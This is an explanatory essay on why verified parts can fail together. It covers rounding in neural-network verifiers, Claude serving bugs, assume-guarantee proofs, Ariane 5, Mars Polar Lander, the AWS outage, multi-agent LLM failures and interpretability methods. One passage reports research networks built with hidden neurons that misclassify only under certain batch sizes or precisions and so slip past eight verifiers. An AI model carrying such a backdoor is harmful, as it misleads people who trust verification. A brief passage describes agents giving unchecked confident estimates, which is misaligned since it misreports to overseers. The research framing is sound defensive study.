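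The verifier's own rounding partly caused those failures. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a more careful verifier would not be enough. Even if the verifier handled real numbers perfectly, its result would apply to a network that computes without rounding, and the deployed network rounds. The order of the deployed network's additions also depends on the hardware, the software and the number of inputs it processes together. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next.

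To demonstrate the danger, they built networks with a hidden neuron that computes a sum like the ones in the table. Depending on the result, the network either works normally or gives wrong labels. One of these networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly when a graphics processor handled ten at a time, but only 0.11% when the same processor, running the same software, handled them one at a time.

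Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers on these networks. All eight missed a network that misbehaved only at a particular numerical precision. They also missed one designed to misbehave when numbers are added in rare orders, although none of the environments in the experiment triggered this misbehavior.

Neither paper measures how often rounding changes a label in ordinary use. Jia and Rinard searched for borderline images, and Szász and colleagues sabotaged their networks. But a robustness proof is supposed to cover every image within the limit, so one counterexample refutes it. Such sabotage is a particular concern for anyone who accepts a stranger's network because a verifier approved it.

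As with timing, the remedy is to put the missing detail into the mathematical model. Szász and colleagues say that a verifier can give a valid guarantee if the deployed network always adds in the same order and the verifier exactly matches that order and the network's precision and rounding. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed amounts, so that rounding errors can be eliminated. Proving robustness for a slightly larger ε than necessary is not enough, because the effect of rounding has no general limit.

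### Three faults in serving Claude

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. When Anthropic received similar complaints after launching Claude 3, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment that Willison quotes, that the model file never changes and that every server loads the same file and runs the same software. The 2025 complaints were justified. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributed the worse answers to "infrastructure bugs alone", and none of the three faults it describes was a change to the weights.

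The first fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed traffic. The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's AI chips (TPUs). It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

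The third fault involved the compiler that translates the model's calculations into TPU instructions. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and separate code then picks one. To avoid very unlikely tokens, this code considers only the most probable ones, stopping when their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the model produces these probabilities:

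| Token | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| a | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| the | 0.015 | 0.995 |

The model gave "Paris" a probability of 95%, so the code should nearly always have picked it over the other two candidates, "a" and "the". But the fault sometimes removed the most probable token from the list, leaving only "a" and "the".

Anthropic traced this to two problems. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster, so different operations could give different answers about which token was most probable. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025, when engineers believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed the second problem. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens returned completely wrong results for some batch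 sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and the error could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's regular evaluations did not reveal the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens, did more of the calculation in 32-bit precision, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use. A software developer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately.

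### What an analysis of the weights covers

Someone who understood Claude's weights perfectly could have predicted that "Paris" would get a probability of 95%, but not that the user would see "a", because the error happened after the model had calculated the probabilities. Recordings of the model's activations on the faulty servers would also have missed the error. They would include the effects of rounding inside the network, which an analysis of the weights in exact arithmetic leaves out, but not what other code does with the network's output.

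A model's input can also cause failures. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explained another decline, this time in its programming assistant. The software that runs the models was working properly. One cause was an instruction Anthropic had added to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. It limited text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Another cause was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, which made it seem forgetful. The weights determine how a model responds to its input, but not which instructions the product adds or what text it deletes.

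An analysis of the weights therefore supports conditional claims, such as "given this text and this arithmetic, the network will assign these probabilities". To apply such a claim to a service, engineers also need to know what text reaches the model, which number formats and order of operations the servers use, and how the software chooses each token. They can check much of this with ordinary tests, such as sending the same text to each type of server and comparing the probabilities with those from a trusted implementation. They also need to test the code that selects tokens, because it could discard a likely token such as "Paris" even if the probabilities matched on every server.

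## When properties of the parts carry over to the whole

A conditional claim about a part is useful only once someone has shown that its conditions hold, which usually depends on the other parts. A property *composes* if the whole has it whenever all the parts do. Suppose a program passes a list of payments through five stages. If every stage preserves the order of the payments, so does the program. But if every stage takes less than a second, the program may still take more than a second.

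### Assumptions and guarantees

No part works in every environment. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, give the example of a circuit with an input wire at a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, which may then produce an output outside its intended range. A specification for a reusable part therefore needs an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the part delivers while the assumption holds. For two parts, *assume-guarantee reasoning* goes like this:

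1. If assumption 1 holds, part 1 delivers guarantee 1.
2. If assumption 2 holds, part 2 delivers guarantee 2.
3. The two guarantees together imply both assumptions.
4. Therefore the whole delivers both guarantees.

Abadi and Lamport illustrate this with a program that finds the largest number that divides both a and b. One process subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and another subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. If a starts at 6 and b at 4, a becomes 2, then b becomes 2, and the answer is 2.

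In a more realistic version, the first process copies b and then subtracts the copy. If b changed from 4 to 3 in between, the process would subtract 4 when it should subtract 3, so it relies on b staying the same while a is larger. The other process satisfies this condition because it changes b only when b is larger. It relies on a staying the same while b is larger, and the first process satisfies that condition.

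Step 3 can be the weakest part of the argument. For the Core i7, Intel proved the execution cluster's guarantees but relied on simulation to check the cluster's assumptions about the rest of the chip. In step 4, engineers get only the guarantees that someone wrote down, so a cluster could follow the agreed memory procedure and still report the wrong kind of fault.

### When each part relies on the other

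In the example, each process relies on the other, and circular arguments like this can fail. If two people each promise to come to a party provided the other comes, both can stay home without breaking a promise.

Abadi and Lamport show the difference with two processes, C and D. Each has an output that starts at 0, and each repeatedly copies the other's output.

| Guarantee of each process, assuming the same of the other | Does the pair deliver it? |
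|---|---|
| My output is always 0 | Yes |
| My output is eventually 1 | No, both outputs stay at 0 forever |

Each process meets both specifications. If D's output eventually became and stayed 1, C would copy it, and D would do the same with C's output, but nothing ever produces the first 1.

"Always 0" is a *safety property*, which means that nothing bad ever happens. If the outputs ever stopped being 0, one process would have to change first, or both would have to change at once. Either way, a process would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held, which its specification rules out. This argument doesn't work for "eventually 1", which is a *liveness property*, meaning that something good happens sooner or later, because there is no first moment at which a process violates such a property. *Composition* (Lamport, 1998) explains that a violation of a safety property happens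 at a particular point, but a liveness property can still come true after any finite wait.

Even for safety properties, the four steps are not valid when "if" has its ordinary logical meaning. Suppose both assumptions and both guarantees are the statement 0 = 1. Steps 1 to 3 are then true, because a false statement implies anything, but step 4 concludes that 0 = 1. Abadi and Lamport fixed this by requiring each guarantee to hold for at least one execution step longer than its assumption. No part can meet that requirement with 0 = 1, because it is false from the start. With sensible guarantees, both guarantees hold at the start, so both assumptions do too. The guarantees therefore hold at the next execution step, and the same reasoning applies to each later one, as with an invariant. The parts must also change separate sets of variables, and liveness properties need a more complicated rule.

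This reasoning is easy to get wrong. According to the commentary on an earlier paper, *Composing Specifications* (1993), its authors convinced themselves of incorrect results several times and found the errors only by trying to write structured proofs.

### Lamport's case against proving systems part by part

Lamport subtitled his 1998 paper "A Way to Make Proofs Harder". He argues that dividing a proof along the boundaries between processes rearranges its steps without removing any, and that engineers also have to invent assumptions about the other parts and check that those parts satisfy them.

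In a later comment on *Composition*, he calls the usual approach "rather silly" and gives the example of mutual exclusion, which requires that two processes never use something at the same time. Suppose two processes share a printer, and each may print only while it holds the single key. The proof relies on the invariant that the key is always in exactly one place, either on its hook or with one process. Taking or returning the key preserves this invariant. Because the invariant concerns the hook and both processes, nobody would find it by studying one process alone.

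Lamport makes two exceptions. The extra work is worthwhile if it makes the pieces small enough for a computer to check automatically. It is also unavoidable when engineers want to use a part in several systems, since they don't know what the other parts will be.

His objection concerns the effort that assume-guarantee proofs take, not their validity. He also estimates that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the detailed specification. One design for keeping a computer's memory caches consistent is 1,900 lines long, 38 times as long as the 50-line algorithm he compares it with, so he expects its proof to be about 1,500 times as long. Dividing the proof between processes would not change that.

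### Ariane 5 and an assumption that nobody rechecked

The European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course about 37 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996, then broke up and exploded. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the failure to software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4.

The software ran in the two units that measured the rocket's position and movement. It converted the horizontal bias, a value that depends on the rocket's horizontal speed, from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight, so the value was too large and the conversion caused an error.

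The engineers had found seven variables at risk of such an error, but they protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They believed that the other three, including the horizontal bias, were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

In assume-guarantee terms, the conversion was safe if the horizontal bias stayed within range. Someone had to show that Ariane 5's trajectory would keep it there, but the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables.

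Other assumptions turned one bad conversion into the loss of the rocket:

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| An error means that the hardware has failed, so the unit should shut down | The hardware was healthy |
| If one unit fails, the backup will still work | The backup ran the same software and had stopped one cycle earlier, within 72 milliseconds |
| The numbers sent to the main computer describe the flight | The failing unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer used to steer |

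The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart. The calculation that caused the error had no purpose after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because, on earlier Arianes, this had allowed a quick restart after a late pause in the countdown. Engineers had used the feature once, in 1989, and Ariane 5 did not need it.

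The supplier had followed the specification, which required the unit to shut down after any such error. Lions reports that a ground test with simulated signals for the new trajectory would have exposed the problem. But nobody ran that test, and the simulations of complete flights used software models instead of the real units. The board also said that the specification of every mission-critical device should state the device's operating limits.

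The board's account describes no formal proof, so Ariane 5 is not an example of a proved component failing. But a proof that assumed the same range of values would have been equally useless on the new trajectory.

### Two secure systems that leak when joined

Some properties can hold for two parts, with every assumption satisfied, and still fail for the whole. The classic example is *noninterference*, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs. Goguen and Meseguer's original definition requires that removing all the secret inputs leave the public outputs unchanged.

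That definition applies to deterministic systems, which always give the same outputs for the same inputs. For nondeterministic systems, researchers have used a looser condition called *deducibility security*. It requires that whatever public users see be consistent with every possible sequence of secret inputs, so that they can't rule any sequence out.

McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, examined whether a combined system keeps the security properties of its parts. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report that McCullough co-wrote, gives a worked example with two systems, A and B.

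System A counts the secret messages it receives and sends. At some point it announces "stop" publicly and then reports whether the count was odd or even. This reveals nothing about the secret inputs, because A can send any number of secret messages. If the report is "odd", A may have received one message and sent none, or received none and sent one. System B works the same way, except that it waits to receive "stop" from outside.

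Now connect them so that each receives the other's secret messages and A's "stop" goes to B. Both systems count every message between them, but only one of them counts a secret input from outside. Suppose that any such input goes to A:

| Secret inputs from outside | Messages between A and B | A reports | B reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | odd | odd |
| 0 | 4 | even | even |
| 1 | 3 | even | odd |
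| 1 | 4 | odd | even |

If the two reports differ, a public user knows that someone entered a secret input. The random messages hide the input in either report alone, but they affect both counts equally, so comparing the reports cancels them out. This leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues note that designers can combine slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

McCullough also found a stronger property that does compose, called *restrictiveness*. It requires, among other things, that a secret input immediately followed by a public one has the same effect on public behaviour as the public one alone. System B fails this test, because a secret input just before "stop" switches its report between odd and even. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) presents the result that joining restrictive systems gives a restrictive whole. For the deterministic machines that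 Goguen and Meseguer considered, noninterference and restrictiveness are the same property, so the problem arises only in nondeterministic systems.

Whether a property carries over also depends on how the systems connect. A and B send each other messages, which creates a feedback loop. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes when there is no feedback, and gave a method for preserving it when there is. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions*, found that several related properties carry over when one system feeds into the next but not, in general, when the second also feeds back into the first.

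### Properties of sets of runs

Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain in *Hyperproperties* that noninterference, unlike many properties, can't be checked one run at a time. You can tell from a record of a single run whether it broke the rule "never write to the network after reading a file". But if a record shows a secret bit of 1 and a public output of 1, you can't tell whether the program leaked the bit. You also need to know what it could have output if the bit had been 0.

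Clarkson and Schneider call a property of the whole set of possible runs a *hyperproperty*. Average response time is another example. If three runs take 0.5, 0.6 and 1.6 seconds, the average is 0.9 seconds, so the system meets a one-second limit on the average, but only because the two faster runs offset the slow one.

Removing possible runs can break a hyperproperty such as secrecy. Suppose a specification allows a program to output 0, 1 or the secret bit. An observer who sees a 1 can't tell for certain what the secret is, because the program could have output 1 either way. A version that always outputs the secret bit has only runs that the specification allows, so it still satisfies every property of single runs that the specification guarantees, but it reveals the secret.

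Joining A and B removes runs too. When they are separate, A can send three messages while B receives four. Once they are joined, B receives exactly what A sends, which rules out the combinations that would have hidden the secret input.

McLean points out that Abadi and Lamport's method of composition covers only properties of single runs, so it does not apply here. Some hyperproperties do compose, but this has to be proved separately, as McCullough did for restrictiveness. Engineers can also check some hyperproperties by running two copies of a system side by side and treating the pair as one larger system. Schneider's *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* describes how this lets existing tools check them as ordinary properties. The proof of the Granite processor used a similar comparison.

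Some claims about language models are of this type. If a model rejects a job application, you can't tell from that answer alone whether the applicant's name mattered. You also need to know what the model would have answered under another name. Checking the network's parts one at a time may not settle the question either. You could learn nothing about the name from either of two neurons alone but work it out from both together, as with the reports from A and B.

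### Errors that grow from layer to layer

Explanations of neural networks are usually approximate, so people who combine them also have to combine their errors. Suppose researchers explain each of a network's L layers separately, and each explanation predicts its layer's output to within an error of e. Suppose also that each layer magnifies the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most K. If K is 1.5, inputs that differ by 0.1 produce outputs that differ by at most 0.15.

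To predict what the whole network does, the researchers feed the first explanation's output into the second explanation, and so on. The first output may be wrong by e. The second layer can magnify that to Ke, and its explanation adds another e:

after 1 layer: e

after 2 layers: Ke + e

after 3 layers: K²e + Ke + e

after L layers: e × (Kᴸ − 1) / (K − 1)

With e = 0.01 and K = 1.5, the largest possible error grows as follows:

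| Layers | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.0475 |
| 12 | 2.57 |
| 24 | 337 |

If no output is larger than 1 in size, two outputs can differ by at most 2. A guarantee that the prediction is within 337 of the truth is then uninformative, because a random guess within the same limit would also satisfy it.

The error can reach 337 only in the worst case, when every layer magnifies it by the full 1.5 and the errors all add up. Random errors would partly cancel, but that alone doesn't help much. If the errors were independent and typically 0.01 in size, and every layer still magnified them by 1.5, the total would typically be about 150.

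The amount of magnification matters much more. These are the limits for 24 layers with e = 0.01:

| K | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.1 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 337 |

K describes error growth in the most sensitive direction on the most sensitive input, and the errors that actually occur may grow much less. Researchers could therefore use a smaller K that holds for a particular kind of text. The result would then depend on an environment assumption, which they would have to recheck for other text, just as Ariane's engineers needed to recheck the range for a new trajectory.

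They could also explain several layers as one block. A block may magnify errors less than its layers' separate limits imply, because the direction that one layer magnifies most may not be the one that the next layer magnifies most. Eight layers with K = 1.5 could in theory magnify an error almost 26 times. If an analysis of the whole block showed that it at most doubles errors, and the explanation of each block was still accurate to 0.01, the total error across three such blocks would be at most 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.07. More accurate explanations help too, but with 24 separate layers and K = 1.5, each layer's explanation would have to be accurate to about 0.000003 to guarantee a total error of at most 0.1.

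The calculation assumes that each explanation's error is at most e on the inputs it receives. After the first layer, those inputs are the previous explanation's slightly wrong outputs instead of the network's real activations. If researchers have checked an explanation only on real activations, its error on these inputs may be larger than e. They then need a limit on how much the explanation magnifies errors, as well as a limit on how much the layer does.

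Error limits of this kind work well when people can prove every number in them. Harrison verified Intel's tangent function by separately proving limits on the errors from reducing the input to a small range, from stored constants, from an approximate formula and from rounding. The error from reducing the input was difficult to limit near multiples of π/2, where the reduced number is tiny and even a small error matters, so he needed to know how close a floating-point number can get to such a multiple. The tangent has a known formula and only a few stages, whereas a network's layers have no formula that people chose in advance. So far, researchers have mainly attempted comparable proofs, called compact proofs, for very small networks.

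For a large network, researchers can compare the combined explanation's predictions with the network's real outputs. This measures the total error directly, including the effect of any errors that cancel out, but only for the inputs they try.

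## Failures in which every part worked as specified

Composition rules guarantee only the properties that somebody wrote down, so failures can still emerge from how working parts are combined. For example, the miswired adder computed 1 + 0 as 3.

Engineers can fix a broken part by replacing it, but if they replaced both halves of the miswired adder with perfect new ones without changing the wiring, it would still compute 3.

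An unmet assumption can cause an emergent failure, as on Ariane 5. Emergent failures can also happen when every assumption holds, as with McCullough's two secure systems that leaked information when joined.

Anyone who knows how the adder's wires run can work out that it will give 3. Engineers could likewise have predicted the failures described below from facts that somebody already had, but nobody did so in time. Calling such failures "emergent" therefore doesn't mean, as it would for some philosophers, that nobody could derive them from the parts even in principle.

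### Reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that people often confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which she defines as unplanned and unacceptable losses, such as the loss of a spacecraft or money.

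A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while releasing poison into its surroundings. Operators who ignore their instructions are unreliable, but they have sometimes prevented accidents by doing so when the instructions were unsafe. A stronger tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse.

Engineers can measure the reliability of a valve on its own, but they can't say whether the valve is safe without knowing the plant around it. In one of Leveson's examples, the safety of a chemical reactor depends on how the states of the catalyst valve and the water valve relate. Neither valve's specification would contain a requirement about that relationship. Leveson calls an accident that arises from interactions between working parts a *component interaction accident*.

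She recommends that engineers first state a constraint on the whole system that prevents the loss, such as "the descent engines must stay on until the spacecraft reaches the surface", and then work out what the parts must do to enforce it.

### Perrow's "normal accidents"

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in some systems. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) summarise his theory in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. A system is *interactively complex* if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't quickly understand. It is *tightly coupled* if a change in one part rapidly affects many others. Perrow held that systems with both properties will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, and that people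 should not build such systems if an accident would be extremely serious.

He also thought that safety devices could make matters worse by adding complexity. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature. In 1966, it broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Perrow was mainly concerned with small failures that combine, so the accidents he describes usually involve a broken part and are not emergent failures in the strict sense. Dulac and colleagues extend the idea to parts that have not failed, but they reject his conclusion. Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, the addition of backups and protective devices. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart that they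 have time to correct a mistake. Designers also don't have to foresee every cause of an accident, since lifeboats help whatever made the ship sink.

Many of Perrow's cases can also be read as ordinary failures of design or management. At the Fermi reactor, a badly designed fitting came loose. At Three Mile Island, according to Leveson, operators contributed to the accident by following instructions from their training, which suggests that the instructions were at fault. According to *safe by design* (2020), a Surfing Complexity blog post about her work, Leveson attributes all accidents to design error. These readings weaken the claim that such accidents are inevitable but don't refute it, because finding a design error after an accident doesn't show that anyone could have found it beforehand.

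The theory is also hard to test because complexity and coupling have no agreed measure, so people can reclassify a system to suit its safety record. Other researchers pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control as complex, tightly coupled systems with few accidents. Dulac and colleagues replied that neither is complex or tightly coupled. They accept Perrow's more modest claim that both properties increase the risk of accidents, which is easier to defend.

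### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. It sent no data during descent, so the cause is not certain. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, concluded in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the engines had most probably shut down too early.

Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to signal contact with the ground. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. It read each sensor 100 times a second, and if two readings in a row showed contact, it set a flag recording contact for that leg. The software could stop the engines only after the radar had measured an altitude of 40 metres.

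The legs unfolded much higher up, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute, and the movement could make a sensor briefly signal contact:

| Moment | Sensor | Flag | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | No contact | No | Nothing |
| The legs unfold at about 1,500 metres | Contact, briefly | Yes | Nothing, because it can't stop the engines yet |
| The lander continues down | No contact | Still yes | Nothing |
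| The radar measures 40 metres | No contact | Still yes | Stops the engines |

At 40 metres the software also checked for faulty sensors, but the sensor passed because by then it was correctly showing no contact. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres a second instead of the planned 2.4.

A false signal had to last at least 10 milliseconds to cause two readings in a row, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. Engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice at temperatures like those on Mars. The signals from its three legs lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in one test and 16, 12 and 25 in the other. In each test, one leg's signal exceeded 20 milliseconds, which would have been enough to stop the engines. The software for the next lander had one extra line, which reset the flag to "no" before each new decision.

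Leveson cites the loss of Mars Polar Lander as a component interaction accident, in which the legs and the software both met their requirements. The review board, however, wrote that the software "was not properly implemented". They disagree because the software had two specifications. The requirements for the whole lander prohibited the software from using the sensor data until the lander had descended to a set altitude, at first 12 metres and later 40. JPL found that the engineers who wrote the more detailed software requirements left this rule out. The software arguably met the detailed requirements but not those for the whole lander, so every part worked as specified only if the software is judged by the detailed requirements.

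Different people understood different parts. A leg test on 16 June 1997 revealed the false signal. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the code without the person responsible for the sensors. In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring error blocked the sensors' signals. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 experts listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of the software reassured them. An engineer discovered the fault while testing the next lander, after pressing the touchdown button too early, letting go, and being surprised that the engine shutdown still followed.

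JPL describes reviews, tests and simulations of the software, but no formal proof. A model of the whole landing sequence could have exposed the fault, even if it included only a sensor, the flag and the 40-metre rule. An engineer could have used a computer to check that the engines stop only if a sensor shows contact below 40 metres, while allowing any sensor reading above that height. The computer would soon have found a sequence that breaks the rule: contact, contact, no contact, 40 metres, shutdown. The engineer would not have needed to know about the false signals. But if the model had assumed that sensors signal contact only on the ground, the same check would have approved the faulty software.

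Ordinary testing could have worked too. JPL says that a test of the omitted requirement could have caught the problem.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and databases to other organisations. On 19 and 20 October 2025, many of its services in northern Virginia failed or slowed down over more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the system that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use.

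Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the addresses of machines that can take the request. Because the available machines keep changing, a program called the Planner regularly writes a new list of them, called a plan. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate locations so that the system can keep working if one fails.

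Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks that the plan is newer than the one already in use. After it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older than the one it has just applied. Suppose Enactor A is working on plan 10 and Enactor B on plan 50:

| Step | Plan in use for DynamoDB's main address |
|---|---|
| A checks that plan 10 is newer than plan 9, then runs into long delays | 9 |
| B applies plan 50 | 50 |
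| A, relying on its earlier check, applies plan 10 | 10 |
| B deletes old plans, including plan 10 | None |

The numbers are invented, but the events follow the order AWS describes. DynamoDB's main address no longer pointed to any server. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand.

AWS calls the fault a "latent defect" in the address system and does not publish specifications for the separate programs. But each step did its job. Plan 10 was newer when A checked it and old by the time B deleted it. With only one Enactor, the check could not have gone out of date. AWS ran three to make the service more resilient, so the outage supports Perrow's warning about redundancy.

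AWS restored the addresses after a little over two and a half hours, but by then the failure had spread to other systems through the tight coupling that Perrow described. The system that manages AWS's physical servers needs DynamoDB to renew a lease on each server every few minutes, so leases ran out while DynamoDB was unreachable. When it came back, so many servers needed new leases at once that attempts timed out before finishing and had to be queued again. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines. Later, newly started computers came into service before their network settings had arrived, so they failed health checks, and automatic safeguards removed working capacity.

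A model of two Enactors, a few plans and the deletion step should have been enough to find the original fault. The rule to check is that no Enactor deletes a plan in use. A *model checker*, a program that tries every possible order of steps in a model, would find the sequence in the table, but only if the model treated checking a plan and applying it as separate steps. If it combined them, B could never act in between, and the model would not contain the fault. A model this small also would not predict the trouble with the leases, which depended on how many servers were waiting and how long each renewal took.

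AWS mentions no formal model of this system and lists none among its planned changes. It switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against applying wrong plans. It also planned a new test of how the lease system recovers, and a limit on how much capacity the health checks can remove at once. The limit loosens the coupling, as Dulac and colleagues recommend.

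### Teams of language-model agents

Developers also build systems from several language model agents, where one might plan a program, another write it and another test it. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* that such systems often do little better than a single agent on popular benchmarks.

To find out why, they collected 1,642 records of agents at work, from seven software frameworks for building such teams. Human experts studied 150 of the records closely and identified 14 kinds of failure. Their agreement on how to label failures was high, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model then labelled most of the collection. The failures fell into three groups:

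| Group | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| System design, such as unclear tasks or roles | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents, such as poor communication | 32.3% |
| Checking of the finished work | 23.5% |

Coordination accounts for about a third of the failures by the narrowest definition, and about three quarters if you also count the way developers divided up the work. These are shares of the failures found, so they don't show how often teams fail. The study used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best, and the proportions may differ for newer models.

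These figures do not show that a third of the failures were emergent. An agent that leaves out something another agent needs may have made a mistake, and no precise specification exists to settle whether it did. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) still concludes from the three groups that people can place checks on the instructions each agent receives, what agents hand to one another, and the finished result.

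*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples closer to an emergent failure, from teams of agents estimating probabilities. In one team, agents criticised one another's answers, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These individual cases show how such failures can happen, but not how common they are.

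*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication failures in more detail. It covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same failures occur in discussions that reach the right answer. It allows more than one label per failure because several causes often interact.

The preceding studies all start from visible failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) instead examines incidents in an agent system in everyday use where no task visibly failed and every automatic monitor showed normal status. People discovered the problems hours to months later.

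## What it takes to understand a part of a neural network

To foresee a failure like the miswired adder's, an engineer has to know what the parts do. Chip designers know this because they designed the parts, but researchers studying a neural network have to infer what its parts do from the finished network. They usually have no correct answer to check their conclusions against.

### A chip studied as if it were a brain

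In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by studying a machine that people already understood, the 6502 processor used in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its roughly 3,500 transistors and built a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the simulation and treated three games as the chip's behaviours.

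Neuroscientists learn about a brain region from what an animal or patient can no longer do when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording damaged the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game:

| Effect of the damage | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game failed | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
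| All three games failed | 1,560 |

A transistor does a small job, such as forming part of an adder, and isn't specific to any game. Someone who knew nothing about chips might still conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors".

The other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched at rates that depended on the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting that brightness. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the chip's registers affect its accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. None of the methods revealed that a processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to the arithmetic unit and stores the result, which is what computer science students learn about it.

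Jonas and Kording already had the state of every transistor at every moment, so more data would not have helped. They could also predict anything the chip would do by running the simulation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the same situation in neural networks. Researchers can calculate a network's output for any input and change any number inside it without understanding how it works.

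Jonas and Kording give two reasons for the failure that researchers can address. First, a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so it is hard to tell from a crash which function a transistor served. They would have learned more from a chip that repeated a single calculation. Second, they searched without a theory. Someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for an adder. People who study neural networks can choose a narrow task and start from a guess about how the network does it.

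### How researchers test a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did both with GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. They proposed a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups for the task described earlier, in which the model should predict that John gave the drink to Mary.

The measure of performance was the gap between the scores the model gives the two names. Over many sentences, the gap averaged 3.56 in favour of the right name. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

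To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues had to switch off other heads. Setting a head's output to zero can disrupt the model for irrelevant reasons, because later parts may rely on the output's usual level. They instead replaced each output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The average preserves the information that a name should come next, but not which name. They then applied three criteria.

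*Faithfulness* requires the circuit to perform about as well as the whole model when every head outside the circuit is turned off. The circuit's gap was 3.10, or 87% of the model's.

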